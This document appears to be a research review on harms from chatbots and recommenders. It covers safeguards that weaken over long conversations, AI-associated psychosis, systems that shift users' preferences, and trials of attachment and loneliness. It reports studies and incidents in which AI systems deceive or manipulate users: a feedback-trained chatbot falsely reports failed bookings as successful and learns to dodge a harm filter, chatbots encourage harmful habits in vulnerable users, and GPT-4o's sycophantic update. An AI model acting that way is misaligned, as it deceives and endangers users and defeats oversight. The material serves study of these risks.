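In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages.

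Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested this on five models. A researcher had played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team gave each model all of this conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a message from Lee about, for example, stopping his medication or cutting off his family. Human raters gave each reply separate scores for risk and safety, from 0 to 3.

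GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history, with no clear change after that. The other two models became safer. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79, but Claude's fell to 2.47 with the full history. These two models used what Lee had already said as evidence that he was unwell, and often apologised for having encouraged him.

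So a long history doesn't have to make a model worse. But the later turns were also more extreme, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of its content. It also used a single story and, in nearly every case, a single reply. Studies with simulated users have covered more cases. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusional language increased over conversations between simulated users and three models. *SimAI* (2026) tested three models with 42 simulated users and found failures like those that Nicholls and colleagues saw. In such studies, though, any change in the user is also the output of a language model.

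In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 extracts from the real chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had newer models reply at each point where the original chatbot had replied. When the models were also given the 350 messages that came before an extract, they failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. The models may have been partly imitating bad replies earlier in the log. After the researchers allowed for that, 100 extra messages still made delusional replies about 4 percentage points more common.

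GPT-5.4 was among the models that got worse with more history, whereas GPT-5.2 got better with Lee's history. Lee's story is full of obvious warning signs, and the problem may be harder to see in real logs, which were also longer.

Newer models seem safer overall. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 16 per cent of the time in these extracts, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-4o when the researchers ran it again. The original chatbots' rate was 86 per cent, but that comparison is less fair because the researchers had chosen the extracts for their bad replies, so almost any new reply would look better. Progress was uneven, and a version of Grok 4.20 still gave delusional replies 70 per cent of the time.

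Prompting may counteract the drift during a conversation. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, used nine simulated users, 12 turns and automated judges. Regular prompts to keep the conversation grounded reduced the chatbot's endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. A single safety instruction did about as well.

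### How common severe cases are, and what causes them

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, and other researchers found a similar rate of severe distortions of reality in conversations with Claude. OpenAI reported 900 million ChatGPT users earlier in 2026, and 0.07 per cent of them would be about 630,000 people. Nicholls and colleagues point out that the definitions are broad and that delusional beliefs are not especially rare in the general population. Many of these people would presumably have had such symptoms without a chatbot.

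Counts of known cases are far lower. By the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, and reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These counts include only people who came forward or whom others noticed. The number of people chatbots have made ill could be far from either figure.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Dohnány and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases reinforce each other, and that vulnerable users are the ones at risk. Reported cases often involve an earlier psychotic or mood disorder, stimulant use, isolation or lack of sleep. Others involve people with no psychiatric history, like Torres, although he was already taking ketamine. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet shown that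 chatbots cause the psychosis. The label "psychosis" is also disputed, because most of these people have delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that an unusually large share of cases are first episodes of psychosis. This might mean that chatbots bring on illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well. But everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, and people often become withdrawn and preoccupied beforehand, which could lead them to talk to a chatbot more.

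A person who was already vulnerable can also be harmed by the chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* suggests that chatbots may turn a harmless odd idea into a clinical problem by making the person more convinced of it and preoccupied with it. Without the chatbot, the person might have had the same idea but never become ill. Symptoms should appear before use increases if illness usually drives the heavy use, and afterward if chatbots bring on the illness. Researchers could check the order by linking chat logs to health records, as Morrin proposes, though the first symptoms of psychosis are often hard to date.

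## Systems that change what their users want

Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a similar case to raise a problem for anyone who wants AI systems to do what people want. The usual training methods assume fixed preferences, so they don't settle whether the assistant should follow Alice's earlier request or her later one.

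The problem is harder if the assistant helped change Alice's mind. Suppose its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it scored better in training by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. The assistant has done an excellent job by her present preferences, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

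### Bob, Diana and the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues (2024) start from the Markov decision process, the kind of planning problem the driving software faced, in which a single reward function scores every step. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state (θ), which covers anything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, such as tastes, beliefs or mood. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same step can therefore receive different scores under different values of θ, so someone has to decide which score to use.

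In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original views. Bob scores each action as follows.

| Bob's views | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, the best policy depends on which Bob does the scoring.

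| Who scores the three steps | Always leave him alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

In the middle row, converting Bob lowers the total by 110 points in the first step, when he gives −100 instead of 10. Each later step then adds 90 points more than it would have without the conversion. Conversion therefore lowers the total over two steps but raises it over three or more. In the bottom row, it raises the total even over a single step, because the converted Bob approves in retrospect.

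Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a second case with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges. Once she is exercising, she is glad of them and would want them even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the later Diana, or at least hesitate. A rule based only on the scores must treat Bob and Diana alike, so whatever makes the two cases different must lie outside the scores.

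Adding up scores given at different times also assumes that they are on the same scale. Suppose a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced would rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers to be left alone both before and after the influence. A system that maximises the total score will influence them anyway, because they then give both options higher scores.

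### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and two more of their examples help show how these differ. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A news reader enjoys clickbait at first, then becomes disillusioned and gets less out of everything the service offers. The table shows what the best policy does under each objective when Bob starts with his original views, Diana starts tired and the reader is not yet disillusioned.

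| Objective | Whose preferences score a step | Bob and Diana | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Influences them | Leaves him alone | News until the last step |
| Final | The person's at the end | Influences them | Pushes him into poetry | News |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves them alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves them alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
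| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person's now, for one step only | Leaves them alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Unanimous (ParetoUD) | Every set the person could come to have, all of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone | News |

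A system that sticks to someone's initial preferences can do a lot of damage, even though that sounds like the cautious choice. It makes Derek a poet and keeps him one while he hates it. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when he first used the system, it would keep him that way, and pull him back if he started to recover. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this reward lock-in.

Under the constrained and unanimous objectives, the system avoids the bad outcome for Bob, Derek and the news reader, but only by doing nothing (ordinary news counts as inaction in the example). Both objectives also rule out Diana's nudge. The unanimous objective is more promising because it would permit a change that every version of the person welcomes. It might permit a language tutor, for example, if both the beginner and the fluent speaker they become prefer the lessons to no lessons. For many products,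 though, some version of the user will object to anything the system does. The paper suggests that designers of such products should ask whether to build them at all.

These are toy examples, and the researchers picked the scores. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The paper also assumes that the designer knows every set of preferences a person might develop and what would cause each one. No company knows this, so the real problem is harder than the one in the table.

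Existing systems resemble some of the riskier rows in the table. Recommenders that maximise clicks over a long period approximate the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Chatbots trained on human ratings are closer to the final objective, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

### How incentives arise without intent

A company can change its users' tastes just by updating its predictions of them. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that alter what they predict. In an example with invented numbers, a video service tries to match the share of true crime in a woman's feed to the share she wants. She would want 20 per cent if the service showed her none, and each percentage point it shows her adds 0.6 points to the share she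 wants. The first version of the feed shows 20 per cent, so she comes to want 32. The second shows 32, which raises the share she wants to about 39. By the sixth version, the feed shows about 48 per cent, and the share eventually levels off at 50.

At 50 per cent the service shows her exactly what she wants, and its prediction error has fallen to zero. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point stable, meaning that the model best fits the data it produces. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if people respond weakly enough to the model. In the example, her appetite must rise by less than one point for each point shown. But a stable point need not be good for anyone. The service's figures would look the same if she had wanted 50 per cent all along.

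No version of that feed gains anything by changing her, because each one is fitted only to her latest behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a system can come to gain from such changes by accident. In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so guessing zero for each gives the lowest expected squared error in the current round. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces error later.

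Learners trained in the ordinary way, to reduce only their current error, did not use the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners then often used the trick. The copying step compares learners after several rounds, so it favours those that have made later rounds easier for themselves. In a simulated news service, the same method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can increase it. A company selects in much the same way when it runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the best figures.

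Other systems are designed to plan several steps ahead. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes gradually moved towards those they expected the feed to serve well. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, which allowed for more engagement. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over ten steps achieved 31 per cent more engagement than one that optimised only for the next step. It did this by moving users into a narrow range of tastes far from where they had started. The one-step recommender moved them in the same direction, but less. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they say this won't be true of every real service.

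### Language models trained on approval

Chatbot developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot towards well-rated replies and away from badly rated ones, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

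Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users tempted by drugs or violence gave high ratings for encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users gave low ratings to replies that admitted the error, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through.

Not all users reward bad advice, so the team also trained the chatbot with most users rewarding good advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage their habits, while treating everyone else properly. In the main version, that information hinted that they were gullible, but the result held without the hint. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent of such users scored no worse than the original model on standard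 tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The experiments involved no real users, the models were small by today's standards, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In most settings, the chatbot learned what users already liked to hear rather than changing what they liked. One setting came closer to changing them. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and they gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

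Six months later, something similar happened in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

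Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the version based on the positive results. OpenAI has since said that it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

The case shows that users' immediate approval can mislead a large developer with plenty of data. It can't show how much of the damage came from the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. It provides almost no evidence about preference shifts, since three days is too short to see whether people come to prefer flattery. The underlying tendency remained after OpenAI withdrew the update, and GPT-4o was still among the riskier models when Nicholls and colleagues tested it with the story of Lee.

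### Short and long training horizons

A training horizon is how far into the future outcomes count toward a system's reward. OpenAI's ratings had a short horizon because people judged a reply soon after reading it. It seems natural to reward the system instead for how users are doing months later. Video services have tried something like this. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), YouTube explored longer horizons partly to move away from clickbait.

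But a longer horizon also gives slower kinds of influence time to raise the score. A system scored on a year of visits could learn a strategy that takes weeks to make somebody dependent, which a system scored on the next click can't. The paper proves a general version of this for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than anything the system could achieve without it, then over a long enough horizon the real-time objective always favours making the change.

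There may be no safe length in between. In one of the paper's constructed examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. Influence earns more in total over any horizon from 6 to 15 steps, and less over any shorter or longer one. Lengthening the horizon from 3 steps to 10 to make the system more far-sighted would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, and lengthening it from 10 to 20 would remove that incentive.

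Optimizing for reward over a longer period helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Clickbait lowers it because disillusioned viewers leave, but compulsive use may not, because someone who can't stop watching keeps producing the clicks and visits that the system is rewarded for.

So far there is little evidence on how language models behave under long horizons. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so this is only weak evidence that longer horizons don't increase harm. They did find plenty of harm with one or two steps, so a short horizon doesn't prevent a model from manipulating people who give high ratings immediately. Short-horizon training can also produce long-horizon behaviour. If a company trains a recommender one recommendation at a time but scores it on the length of the whole visit, repeated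 retraining may gradually have this effect.

*MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a compromise. Each action is rewarded on its own, but part of the reward is an overseer's judgement of whether the action is a good idea in the long run. The system benefits from the overseer's foresight but gets no reward for later outcomes it has engineered. This prevented several kinds of multi-step cheating in the paper's tests, but those tests didn't involve people whose preferences could change. If the overseer is also the user, the system could still gain by winning that person's approval, which is how GPT-4o went wrong.

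### Penalising shifts from a baseline

If adjusting the length of the horizon can't solve the problem, designers could penalise changes in users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) did this by giving each item a user chose three scores, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with a feed that picks items at random. They then trained the recommender on the sum of the scores.

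| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both baselines. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. The paper describes this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. The better totals were also partly to be expected, because the researchers judged the recommenders by the same sum they had used to train the penalised ones. The totals therefore show that the training worked, but not that users were better off.

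A real company can't observe its users' preferences, so the researchers also tested a version that estimates them from past choices. It ranked the systems correctly. But when they used these estimates to train a recommender without the penalty, its estimated total was 7.2 and its true total only 3.4. With the penalty, the two totals nearly matched, at 15.2 and 15.5. The estimates therefore overstated the total most for the unpenalised recommender, the system a test most needs to catch.

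The choice of baseline is just as difficult. A year of random videos would also change a person, so they aren't a neutral baseline, and no one can observe how that person would have turned out without the system. Penalizing all change would also penalize persuasion by good evidence. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. Their method, context swapping, repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it never benefits from changes it has made. The method worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

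### Asking for endorsement and restricting the means

Another proposal is to ask people whether they endorse the change on reflection. Asking afterwards doesn't protect Bob, because the converted Bob would say yes. Asking beforehand does protect him, but it also lets the first Alice veto everything she might later learn. Some philosophers appeal to what a person would want if they were fully informed and thinking calmly. Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that nobody can be put in that condition and questioned.

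Endorsement works better when the person can choose the change in advance and reverse it later. Diana might sign up for nudges on a day when she has energy, with the right to cancel, knowing she will resent some of them. Her consent then covers a particular kind of influence for a particular purpose. Such consent is hard to get for changes nobody foresees. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial described earlier, some people's preferences about whom to confide in shifted even though they hadn't chosen to discuss personal topics.

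The third approach judges how a system changes people and leaves open what they should end up wanting. It would forbid deception and hidden purposes but allow evidence, open argument and reminders that a person can switch off. A feed that wins Bob over with false stories would therefore break the rule, while a trainer that openly nudges Diana would not, a distinction the scores could not capture.

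Williams and colleagues found that such a rule is difficult to enforce during training. They used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, and the filter often missed this. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but borderline ones got through, and the chatbot still learned from them to encourage bad habits. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harm there, even when it made up three quarters of the training material, although it improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests.

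A feed can also change someone without showing them a single false or manipulative item. In the true-crime example, every video might be accurate and every recommendation might match what the woman wanted that month. A rule about means would therefore have to cover the whole sequence of recommendations, for instance by requiring the service to tell her how far her feed has moved since she joined and to let her reset it.

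## Weeks of chatbot use: attachment, loneliness and ties to other people

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may come to want more of its company or less of other people's. Simulated users can't show whether this happens, but several research teams have followed real people through weeks of conversations. They have found signs of attachment more often than signs of damage to people's social lives, though their results depend heavily on what each team compared.

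### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Addiction research distinguishes liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but smokers can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that behaves like a would-be friend can also make liking and wanting diverge.

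The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race, to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and revealed more about itself as the conversations went on. The coldest was formal and distant.

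The researchers made these versions with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote a reply. They had trained the list so that adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. A multiplier (λ) of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 set the strength and direction of the steering. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can undo them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the warmth of strongly steered replies changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models following written instructions. Steering towards warmth also made the model more sycophantic, so sycophancy may account for some of the effects that the researchers attribute to friendliness.

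Most of the results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. A developer who collects ratings after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how engaging people will find a warm chatbot a month later. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

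Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people every Friday how much they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across the whole trial, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots (p = 0.045). Over the same weeks, people felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it.

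Most of that rise in sadness came in the fourth and final week, however, when the question changed from taking a break until Monday to never talking to the chatbot again. The rise is therefore weak evidence that attachment builds up from week to week. The greater sadness with the warm versions is better evidence, because everyone answered the same question on the same days.

Ratings take little effort to give, so the researchers added a test that required people's time. At the end of the month, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot before leaving, and 44 per cent did. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. The share was also fairly high with the coldest version, and 15.8 per cent of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, more than four times the rate with any other version.

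People in the trial who had talked to a warm version also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Discussing emotional topics instead of British politics, which was also assigned at random, added 7.5 points. Among another 1,506 people who had only one session with a chatbot, the warm versions had no clear effect on these plans a month later (1.3 points). Daily conversations with a warm version also made people 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, compared with 0.9 points after one session.

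This comparison suggests that repetition matters, but it has two weaknesses. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots within each study, but not to the studies themselves. The daily users also answered on the day of their last conversation, while the single-session group answered a month after theirs. One session might have had an effect that faded before it was measured, and the effect of twenty might fade as well.

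More warmth didn't always produce more attachment. Sadness, plans for future companionship and seeing the chatbot as a friend all peaked at λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer than older ones, so ordinary chatbots were moving towards the warmth level with the largest effects.

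### One extra case for every 23 people

Kirk and colleagues then grouped participants by how their ratings of liking and wanting the chatbot had changed. Both ratings rose in 45.2 per cent of participants and both fell in 18.1 per cent. Another 13.8 per cent came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0 per cent wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming.

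For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern. Together with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, that implies that roughly 25 per cent of people showed it with the warm version and 21 per cent with the cold one. Emotional topics had about the same effect as warmth, and the estimate for people who had both was one extra case for every 11 people.

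The figure compares two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many people a friendly chatbot harms, or how either kind compares with using no chatbot. It is also imprecise. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and the result (p = 0.025) is compatible with anything from about one extra case in 12 to none.

The word "dependency" also overstates what the sorting shows. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on chatbot use, reserves the term for people who have lost control over their use or whose lives have suffered from it. Someone can be sorry to lose a chatbot, and enjoy it a little less than at first, without meeting either condition. Nor is a share of 23 per cent alarming in itself, since about a quarter of people would have landed in each of the four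 groups if ratings had drifted up or down at random.

### Loneliness and well-being after a month

Growing attachment would be less worrying if it came with better health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) and another for social health (loneliness and contact with others). After four weeks, the difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD in emotional health (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

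These null results have narrow intervals, so a difference of much more than 0.1 SD is unlikely. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the warm and cold versions could have been equally good or equally bad for people.

Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 SD). Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off, and the political group was about 0.09 SD better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking about personal problems kept people from getting a benefit they would otherwise have had. This interpretation relies on the comparison with the one-session group, which they did not randomise, and it is unclear why debating British policy with a chatbot for a month would improve emotional health.

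Giving the chatbot a memory had no detectable effect on how much participants liked it or on their health, and made it seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. Participants did notice the memory, and the half whose chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, against 33.0 in the other half. Memory may have added little because a warm chatbot already feels personal. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. Akbulut and colleagues had also found that memory did little to speed up the growth of closeness over five days.

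To show whether chatbots affect loneliness, a trial needs a group that doesn't use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

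The Replika users did report wanting company more after one week and after two, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. The questions covered only whether someone wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so a person who missed Replika or felt lonelier than usual would have given the same answers.

Four weeks after the trial, 62 per cent of the word-game players who replied said they had carried on playing, and 22 per cent of the Replika users said they had carried on chatting. This suggests that companion apps do not hook everyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who choose such apps, because researchers told the participants which app to use, and they probably had less reason to continue.

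The null result on loneliness is much less informative than the one from Kirk and colleagues. With the 155 people who finished, a simple comparison of the two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD. It would usually miss the effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD that larger trials report. An 80 per cent chance of detecting 0.1 SD would require nearly 1,600 people per group.

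The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran together, was larger but had no group without a chatbot. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. According to Guingrich and Graziano, participants in every condition became less lonely over the month but also socialised less. Both changes were tiny, and without a comparison group they could just as well reflect the time of year. The study of emotional support with ChatGPT described earlier had the same length, daily minimum and topics, so it may well be another analysis of this trial, and the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

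### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Unlike these trials, which all gave people a chatbot, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking one away. The study randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages from other devices.

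About four in five of these people had ever used AI for social purposes, but about 84 per cent said they used it most often for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in their conversations. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That would leave the average member of the two-week group less lonely than about 54 per cent of the one-day group. People in the two-week group also had more in-person contact with others (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD). They dealt with more people each day than the one-day group did, and this difference grew over the two weeks.

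Mood and broader well-being did not change detectably, and neither did the time people spent working.

Zhao and colleagues think AI assistants displace the small exchanges that come with asking other people for help. Without ChatGPT, a person may ring their mother for a recipe or brainstorm with a colleague. In written answers at the end, 7.7 per cent of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI. Another 9.2 per cent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices, which suggests that giving up another screen activity might have helped too. The largest share, 42.3 per cent, had noticed little or no change in their social lives.

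This is the best causal evidence that everyday, practical use can affect loneliness, but it comes from one experiment with several weaknesses. Participants knew whether they were abstaining for two weeks or one day, and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 for complying and the one-day group $5.71, and the extra money might itself have improved people's social lives a little. More of the two-week group finished the study (85.9 per cent against 74.3 per cent). The researchers' statistical corrections for this gave similar results, but such corrections can't account for unmeasured differences. The sample also left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and who might have found abstaining hardest.

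The follow-up is harder to interpret. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, somewhat larger than before. People in the two-week group said they were using AI less than the others, but the records that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups. Perhaps people who had got back into the habit of asking colleagues for help kept it up, or perhaps those who had made an effort to give up AI wanted to believe it had done them good. Only 442 people answered the follow-up, and the loneliness scores are consistent with either explanation.

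### Satisfaction with friends and family

In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d of 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

The researchers think this happened because an agreeable chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, although people there felt no less understood by others. Statistically, the narrower gap accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. That figure is weaker evidence than the difference itself, because the researchers controlled which chatbot people used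 but not how understood they felt. Someone who had a bad week with friends, for example, might find the chatbot more understanding by comparison.

A separate experiment gives the explanation some support. After a single chatbot conversation about a personal problem, 592 people predicted how raising the same problem with someone close to them would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). A rival explanation is that flattery during a quarrel makes people think worse of the other person. The researchers tested this with another 1,099 people and found that one sycophantic conversation did not increase the blame people put on the other person.

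Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though the researchers had listed it in advance. They chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement would matter. The difference between the chatbots might be smaller in everyday conversations. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral chatbot it was compared with may have raised it.

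The finding that time with other people didn't change is consistent with the deactivation experiment. Both chatbots took up the same twelve sessions, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show whether the sessions displaced any of that time. Zhao and colleagues varied whether people used AI at all, which is the comparison needed to detect displacement.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of an agreeable chatbot were not concentrated among people with weaker social networks. Guingrich and Graziano likewise found that more vulnerable Replika users did not report a larger impact on their relationships, but the comparison included just 31 vulnerable people, so it could have detected only a large difference.

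### Whether loneliness or heavy use comes first

The most worrying findings come from non-randomised comparisons. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent longer talking to ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship researchers, describes a survey of 404 people that linked longer chatbot sessions to problematic use, and problematic use to loneliness. In both cases the loneliness may have come first, and heavy users would then be lonelier than light users even if chatbots comforted them.

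A panel study surveys the same people more than once without assigning them to anything, which can help show what came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters and invented companions, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the service intensively at the start were more likely, a year later, to still be using it, to use it for companionship and to share personal matters with it.

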